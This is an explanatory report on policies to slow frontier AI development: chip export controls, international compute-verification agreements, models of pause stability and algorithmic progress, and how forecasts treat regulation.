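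On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord could reveal unsafe practices, but it does not limit compute.

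On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before a system passes each successive level. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals. They did not promise another pause. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, which helps explain why both companies want rules that apply to everyone.

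### Pacing without a building ban

People can support slower AI development without supporting fewer data centres. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and Anthropic is due to be the main user of the Nexus Hubbard site in Texas. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he described opposition to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". The AI Futures Project's compute shares would also let companies buy more chips, as long as they used most of them for customers and safety research.

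Many opponents of data centres, by contrast, object to the building itself, and would gain nothing if it served customers instead of training a model. An AI company could therefore support a limit on training while fighting a local moratorium on data centres. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill is an attempt to unite these opponents with the supporters of pacing by making construction depend on AI safety laws. A deal in which developers paid for their own power could satisfy many of the local opponents, and the supporters of pacing would then lose them as allies.

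## Export controls and international agreements to limit compute

One objection to American limits on training runs is that China would continue its own and take the lead. The United States already restricts China's compute through export controls on AI chips. It adopted these controls for military reasons, not because voters were worried about AI, but they show how much one country can slow another by withholding hardware. Slowing both countries at once would require an agreement, and several groups have worked out what the parties would have to count, inspect and cap.

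### US controls on chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China AI chips above a set performance level or the equipment to make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that the controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the production chain.

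Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit under the limit. It sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, until a second rule banned it too in October 2023. Its next chip for China, the H20, does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed but has faster memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

The rules then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. The Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April, which halted sales, and dropped the Biden rule in May, before companies had to comply. That summer it agreed to grant H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed, to approved Chinese customers if the government received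 25% of the revenue. Under a rule of January 2026, officials review each application, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers.

Permission to sell Nvidia's chips to China has not restored the supply. The Chinese government had been discouraging companies from buying them, and HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's latest revenue forecast assumed no data-centre sales to China.

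China's share of world compute is small. Five American companies held about 71% at the end of 2025, so China held at most about 29%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China, though the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's supercomputers. Neither figure isolates the effect of export controls. American companies would probably have spent more on chips anyway, and Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was still relatively small in scale.

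The gap between known American and Chinese training runs was wider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate of about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Grok-3, an American model released a month later, took about 115 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals about three years of growth, yet the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in capability at only four to eight months. Efficient methods, some of them learned from American developers, presumably made up most of the difference. Export controls on chips therefore seem to have reduced Chinese training compute much more than they delayed Chinese models.

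China cannot avoid the export controls for long by stockpiling chips, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. It loses more compute growth with each new generation it cannot buy, until it can make comparable chips itself. The controls also give China a strong reason to try to make them.

### If the United States slows down alone

Estimates of how long America could pause without losing its lead depend on how Chinese developers make progress. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months, while the AI Futures Project expects it to take about a year.

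Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula that would account for the longer estimate. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so once the leader stops, it contributes less and less. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, then

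catch-up time / original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With *u* close to zero, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If *u* is 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2 and the lead lasts a year. Gan worked backwards to this share from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time, rather than measuring it, so the formula shows what those guesses imply but is no evidence that they are right.

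A leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace when both have the same capability. The leader could stay ahead even if it cut the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 50% to about 0.9%. If it cut that share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

Even if a country keeps its lead, slowing down alone may not make the world safer. Gan tests several of the AI Futures Project's domestic proposals against a follower that keeps racing. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which would take 18 months at full speed.

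| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time along the way (months) | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends when the first country finishes | Chance if the follower also runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months, continue safety research | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 | 41% | 86% |
| Delay before new models may assist research | 3.9 | 87% | 97% |
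| Monthly limit on risk | 1.5 | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies slow the leader late in the period, when models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. All the probabilities are based on the AI Futures Project's guess that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the probabilities themselves. But the ranking depends on what happens after one country finishes. If the follower's programme remains dangerous, an American slowdown achieves little by itself.

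In Gan's model, if export controls cut the growth of the follower's compute from fourfold to twofold a year, its catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, raises it to 14.9. The difference arises because Gan assumes the follower mostly copies the leader. If China relied on its own research, chips would matter more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that China would be more likely to accept limits if the United States had already begun to apply them at home, and that domestic rules might be easier to pass. Opponents of a domestic slowdown want China to agree first.

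Export controls could help or hinder an international agreement to limit compute. If they lead both countries to expect the United States to win the AI race, China has more reason to negotiate and the United States has less. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an article on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh reports that members of the group disagree about whether the controls are worthwhile. Marsh is more confident in two preparations that would be useful under any policy: a registry of AI chips, and a tested way to convert data centres to run approved models but not train new ones.

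### What an agreement would count, inspect and cap

Belfield bases his design on the rules for nuclear material. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that national regulators enforced them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of leading AI chips to any country the agency had not certified. The treaty would need few signatories because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

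Every leading chip would have an identity number in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The latest registered holder would be responsible if a chip went missing, and auditors would visit suppliers and data centres at random. Later chips could verify their location by answering a coded challenge from an inspector's computer, because a chip that had moved far away would take too long to reply. The exporters could also require chips that stop working unless they regularly receive signed permission.

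China would probably not be a founding member of the agreement. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, but an agreement among sellers cannot limit the chips China makes for itself. It would work better on countries that depend on imported chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though they might resent it. Inspections could also take a long time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its standard inspection terms.

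Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a far stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. They believe superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it for as long as safety research requires, possibly decades. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, and Grok 4's training used 500 times as much compute as the limit allows.

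The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but about five years to reach 10^24, so the hardware limit helps enforce the ban on large runs. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance.

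*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes slowing AI development without stopping it for decades. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. Instead, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI equals the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

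Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two countries would enforce it. They would jointly control chip production, trace existing chips through sales records and the power that large sites draw, and move them all into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. The planners expect to find 98.5% of chips. Companies could keep training models in these data centres up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together.

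| Design | Main parties | What it counts | What it inspects | What it caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | United States and allies | Leading AI chips | Suppliers and data centres, at random | Exports to uncertified countries |
| MIRI's draft | United States and China, then all countries | All AI chips, apart from very small clusters | Data centres, chip production and research | Training runs, at 10^24 FLOP |
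| Plan A | United States and China, then others | All AI chips | Licensed data centres and chip factories | The capability of models |

Some checks on compute agreements need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count chips by hand and install cameras to ensure that none leave the building. Establishing what the chips are doing is harder, and Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once leaders, technology or relative power have changed. The parties would also have to trust the original declarations, the equipment and the people who settle disputes.

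Plan A is meant to give both sides a reason to stay in the deal. According to Algorism, each side would keep its newest computers on territory the other could reach, so a country that broke the deal would lose the hardware it hoped to exploit. This may deter cheating, but both governments would have to expose an important military asset to a rival.

Even a nearly complete count can miss a substantial number of chips. If China had 10 million H100-equivalents when the deal began and hid 1.5% of them, it could use those 150,000 chips to repeat Grok 4's training in a little over three months. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which is one reason Plan A does not rely on the agreement lasting much longer than that.

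Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether compute is the right thing to restrict. Plan A lets compute grow and tries to suppress improvements in algorithms. One commenter on the announcement would instead heavily restrict the supply of compute and let work on algorithms continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Another would restrict the exchange of research as well, arguing that a sufficiently good algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. The AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether new systems were safe.

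### How growing compute weakens a pause

A pause in training does not necessarily stop the purchase of chips. Gan shows that this can undermine an agreement even if both countries comply. He assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

Research productivity rises as models improve, because the models help with research. During a pause, productivity stays constant but compute continues to grow. After a year, a country that decided to cheat would have four times as much compute as at the start, and its research would run twice as fast. After two years, it would have 16 times as much compute, and its research would run four times as fast.

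The other country therefore has less time to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch the stationary leader. It would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which extra compute does not accelerate in the model, so the time does not fall to a quarter.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. He scores the outcomes for each country: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1 for an open race. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

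*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Compared with an open race, a country gains 2.2 by cheating successfully and 1.5 by complying with the agreement, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m*, so neither country will pay for *m* above 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only while *w* is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement then no longer benefits both countries enough to cover the cost of enforcing it.

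| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | Cannot begin |

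Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes to survive in this model. But Gan stresses that the dates are illustrative, because he chose the scores and the cost of monitoring without data. When he replaces his milder risks with the AI Futures Project's scenario, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart is not credible.

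Deterrence in the model is also weaker than most governments would accept. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but raising that chance to 90% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

Other assumptions make the problem look worse. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, but the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. His separate formula for two equal countries, in which a 12-month advance would be decisive, puts the limit at month 12.4. With the slower growth, the limit is about month 17. It also depends on the exponent relating progress to compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the limit would fall to about month 8, and with an exponent of one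 quarter it would rise to about month 22. Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in his main example a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader but the leader still finishes first once it resumes.

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because the parties are free to add chips, and it would stop shrinking if they also froze the total amount of hardware. A pause that limits only training is therefore less stable than one that limits chips too. Slower construction of data centres has some value to a government that wants to preserve the option of a pause, even before any agreement exists.

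### How better algorithms defeat a threshold

Under a hardware freeze, researchers could still find ways to train models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A compute threshold has to fall just as fast to keep working, and eventually clusters too small to monitor can train a dangerous model.

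Barnett gives no dates, but arithmetic shows how much depends on the rate. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and MIRI's limits stay fixed.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model takes 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At Epoch AI's central estimate of threefold a year, an agreement's ban would cover the model for over four years. At the top of Barnett's range, it would cover the model for just over one. If the dangerous capability takes ten times as much compute as assumed here, that adds about two years at the slower rate and seven months at the faster one. Nobody knows which capability would be dangerous enough, or how much compute it requires, so the ban could stop working without regulators noticing. Barnett therefore recommends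 acting early.

MIRI's current limit would affect companies and research groups with half a million dollars of equipment, and a limit low enough to offset several years of progress would affect ordinary laboratories. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

Developers could also combine small clusters through distributed training, which lets machines in different places work on one model while exchanging relatively little data. If 100 unmonitored clusters of 16 chips could cooperate without losing speed, they would reach MIRI's banned level in about 18 days. In practice, the connections would slow them down. Regulators could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or look for unusual internet traffic, though capable states might hide that traffic.

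Preventing training is also much easier than controlling a finished model. A model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone.

The argument's weakest assumption is that efficiency would keep improving at its past rate during an agreement. The historical estimates come from a period when researchers could run large experiments and publish freely. MIRI's draft restricts both, and any resulting slowdown would keep the threshold effective for longer. But Barnett expects research restrictions to be hard to verify, especially in classified programmes, and much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

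A lasting agreement would therefore have to limit both hardware and research. Freezing chips addresses the problem in Gan's model, and slowing work on algorithms addresses the one in Barnett's. MIRI's draft restricts research, but it tracks new chips instead of limiting their number. Plan A also allows compute to grow, so it needs good monitoring and a planned end.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not begun to limit it. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

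The measures announced in September did not limit compute. A channel for incidents could help each government understand an accident or an attack by AI agents, but it does not require either to declare its chips or admit inspectors. The White House also showed little interest in slowing down at home. Within days of the announcement, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

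Marsh suggests that a first agreement could have the United States and China share information on AI progress and verify each other's large data centres, without restricting training. This would test the inspection methods that every stricter proposal depends on. Waiting makes the task harder, because both countries install more chips each year and China makes more of its own. The United States could offer easier access to chips in return for inspections, but only while China still wants to buy them.

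## What less compute does to AI capability

A restriction on compute usually slows AI capability by less than it slows compute. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than that share suggests, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Better algorithms also raise effective compute without new chips. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to those algorithms, so a restriction slows capability much more if it also slows that research.

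### Two extremes for algorithmic progress

Without restrictions, training compute grows about 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3×, so effective compute grows about 15×. The two extreme assumptions about restrictions are that efficiency keeps tripling every year regardless of hardware, or that it slows in step with compute. If training compute grows 2.5× a year instead of 5×, its logarithmic growth rate falls by 43%. Under the second assumption, the growth rate of efficiency also falls by 43%, so efficiency improves only 1.9× a year.

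| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute if efficiency keeps tripling | Years to a hundredfold gain | Effective compute if efficiency slows in step | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 1.7 | 15× | 1.7 |
| 4× | 12× | 1.9 | 10× | 2.0 |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 2.3 | 4.7× | 3.0 |
| None | 3× | 4.2 | None | Never |

For a mild slowdown the choice of assumption hardly matters. If growth falls to 4× a year, which would take far more cancelled data centres than opponents have achieved so far, the two answers differ by about six weeks. At 2.5× a year they differ by more than eight months. If training compute stopped growing altogether, effective compute would keep growing at about 40% of its usual rate under the first assumption and not at all under the second. (A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from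 a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that compute and software each contributed half of recent progress. That split would raise the 40% to 50%.)

A one-off loss of compute also sets a developer back further if progress in algorithms depends on hardware. A developer that loses half its compute falls 3.1 months behind if its search for better algorithms continues as before, and 5.2 months behind if that search slows equally.

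### Which techniques a cap would have ruled out

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much hardware algorithmic research has needed. He catalogued 36 techniques used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or the earlier models they were based on. For each technique, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

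Barnett then counted how many of the techniques would have fit under various caps. Either a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that many H100s outside a monitored site. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

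A limit on hardware could block some techniques that a limit on operations would allow. Nine of the 36 techniques used a negligible number of operations, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be shown to work without a full training run. Some of these still need many chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across machines, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

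The method probably understates the effect of a cap. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and the first paper on a technique often tests it only on small models. A research group under a strict cap could have invented the Transformer without learning that it kept working at thousands of times the scale. The catalogue also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and everything developers do after pre-training. The method counts every technique equally, so the half that survives a cap could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

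Researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute. Barnett therefore thinks his counts overstate the effect of caps.

A fixed cap would also become more restrictive each year. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the number of operations used rose 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical new technique in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier training runs used in 2025. However, researchers may have used more chips partly because they had them.

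### Time horizons when compute slows

Time horizons are easier to interpret than effective compute, which is an abstract measure. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

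Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict a much larger effect. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(*A* × *C*)

yearly change in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Effective compute is *A* × *C*, where *A* is the gain from better algorithms and *C* is training compute. *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. If *A* grew any faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than extra experiments could offset.

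Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Given the two equations, this implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. This is the second extreme in the table above, in which algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

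To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family uses the same algorithms throughout. The logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. They estimate that halving training compute with the same algorithms shortens the horizon by about 27%. They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the trend flattens somewhat among the largest models.

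The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown has a financial cause, but in the model, a political restriction with the same effect on compute would delay AI capabilities by the same amount.

| Time horizon | Reliability | Delay compared with the past trend |
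|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if returns to compute diminish | 50% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. The last row uses a curve that fits the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. A slight bend in the curve changes the forecast from two years to seven, which makes it a weak basis for predicting dates, but it suggests that delays could be longer than the straight-line estimates.

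The starting trend is also out of date. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of AI agents had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability before 2028, and the slowdown would delay only tasks that are longer or need higher reliability.

Adding human researchers to Whitfill and colleagues' model changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a much larger difference, but the main model excludes them by assuming that experimental compute is the only constraint on algorithmic progress.

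### When AI does the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software could improve faster and faster even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would provide more and better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. A limit on compute introduced after that point might slow progress very little.

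The model with researchers shows what this would take. If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to *A*, then with fixed hardware

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(αλ − β)

where α is the weight of labour, as opposed to compute, in research. Progress accelerates only if α × λ/β is above 1. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give 0.64, so progress would gradually slow. But both figures describe research by people, and λ/β would only have to be about 1.5 to reverse the answer.

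Even in an automated laboratory, a limit on chips would restrict both the labour and the experiments. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute allows more AI researchers to work and more experiments to run in parallel.

The AI Futures Project has projected the effects of its proposals with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which includes this feedback. The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence and Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The projections assume that the restrictions begin when AI reaches Automated Coder.

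In these projections, reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research delays progress mainly at lower levels of capability. This leaves the same small share for development at every stage, which adds the most time to the early stages because they already take the longest. For example, if the first half of the progress would take 12 months at full speed and the second half six, because AI researchers improve along the way, a cut that makes progress three times slower adds 24 months to the first half and 12 to the second.

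The nine-month rule, which bars models trained in the past nine months from AI research, slows progress less at first, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as useful as a new one. It slows progress more later, as models improve faster. The rule would halve the speed of AI researchers if that speed doubled every nine months, and cut it to an eighth if it doubled every three months.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late in AI development, when more capable models can help more with safety research. But it notes that more time at low capability may be better if companies cannot prevent theft of their models, since rivals would gain less by stealing them.

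In a newer proposal from the group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would limit the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a company uses 64% of its compute on capabilities, as in their example, the cap would cut that compute by about three-quarters, equal to 11 months of growth at 5× a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

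### Using more compute on each answer

A developer that cannot train a larger model can run its existing one for longer on each problem. Accuracy commonly rises by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in this inference compute, a pattern that Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) set out to explain in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The size of the gain depends on how difficult the task is and how good the model already is.

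Game-playing programs show how training and inference can substitute for each other. IBM's Deep Blue relied on search and examined more than 100 million chess positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned during training to judge positions, and it reached superhuman play in Go, a more complex game, while examining far fewer positions.

Substituting inference compute for training compute takes more compute as use grows, because a company trains a model once but runs it for every answer. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B could therefore generate about 47 trillion tokens, or 47 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. If the model generated ten times as many tokens for each answer, a service with a billion queries a day would use that much compute in under five days.

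Longer reasoning is therefore an expensive substitute for more training in a product with many users, but it is affordable for a few valuable tasks such as AI research or hacking. A cap on training runs still allows those uses. Under the AI Futures Project's customer share, customers would even get more compute for each question while the underlying models improved slowly. A shortage of chips restricts both training and longer reasoning.

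### When a restriction ends

How large training runs can be after a restriction ends depends on whether companies could keep adding chips while it lasted. Suppose a two-year ban on larger training runs still lets companies buy hardware to serve customers. If their capacity grows fast enough for training runs to grow 5× a year, they can start a run 25 times as large when the ban ends. If capacity grows 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, the run can be about six times as large. If the restriction instead stops companies from adding hardware, they resume at the scale they had before.

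The table shows how far a developer's effective compute would be behind its old path after two years, assuming capacity would otherwise have grown 5× a year.

| During the restriction | Chips kept accumulating | No chips added |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency kept tripling each year | No lasting delay once the next run finishes | 1.2 years |
| Efficiency did not improve | 0.8 years, shrinking as research resumes | 2 years |

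The AI Futures Project worries most about chips accumulating under an international agreement, which could last for years. It compares compute that nobody is using for capabilities to "dry tinder" and warns of very fast progress if the agreement collapses. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's compute. The group considers this safeguard less important for a domestic slowdown.

The size of the jump in capability after a cap ends is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much algorithms would improve under the cap. Barnett's results suggest that researchers would keep finding new techniques, so developers would emerge with better methods as well as more chips. Developers could also have stockpiled training data. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, delays to experiments also delay algorithmic progress, which takes months to recover.

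The jump may be smaller than the table implies, for practical reasons. A large training run takes months, and methods that worked in small experiments may fail at 25 times the scale. Companies forbidden to train also have less reason to buy chips, and might choose ones suited to serving customers, with weaker connections between them. But those same chips could run large numbers of AI researchers as soon as the ban ends, which would make the jump larger.

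A data-centre moratorium falls between the two columns. During it, developers can still replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings, design new sites, order equipment and raise money. After it ends, they would still have to build the sites, so most of the lost capacity would return gradually. Construction might grow faster than before for a time, if chipmakers and power suppliers could keep up with the backlog.

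## Forecasts that set politics aside and forecasts that add a delay

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true, as in "If no government intervenes, companies will probably have human-level AI by 2034." An unconditional forecast is about what will actually happen, so it has to include the chance that a government does intervene. The two kinds of forecast can give dates years apart for the same technology, and people who quote forecasts often leave out the condition.

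Most published forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate growth in computing power and improvements in methods, and leave politics out. They are therefore conditional, though not all of their authors make this clear. A few authors start from such a forecast and add some years for regulation.

### Forecasts that leave politics out

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shared a *Draft report on AI timelines* that became a common starting point for later work. It concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a visual summary of the report. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using the computation in a human brain as a guide, which is why people call her method "biological anchors". She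 then asked when a company could afford that much:

chance by year *Y* = probability that *R*(*Y*) ≤ *S*(*Y*) × *H*(*Y*)

*R* is the compute required, which falls as algorithms improve. *S* is the money a company will spend on its largest training run, and *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra put *H* at 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a billion-dollar run would have come to 10^26 FLOP. (She later decided that this was almost ten times too low.)

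The formula has no term for government actions such as taxing chips, capping training runs or banning data centres. Cotra acknowledged this, writing that she had not tried to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. One reader of the draft recommended that everyone derive their forecasts from her model and then adjust them for whatever it left out. To account for politics, a forecaster could lower *S* or *H* after some year, or add a delay at the end.

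Cotra's largest known error was technical. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she came close on spending and the price of compute, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over six years, training becomes about five times as efficient at the slower rate and about 730 times as efficient at the faster one. This error made her forecast dates too late, and adding years for regulation would have made them later still. A forecaster who adds a delay should therefore first check that the technical forecast isn't already too slow.

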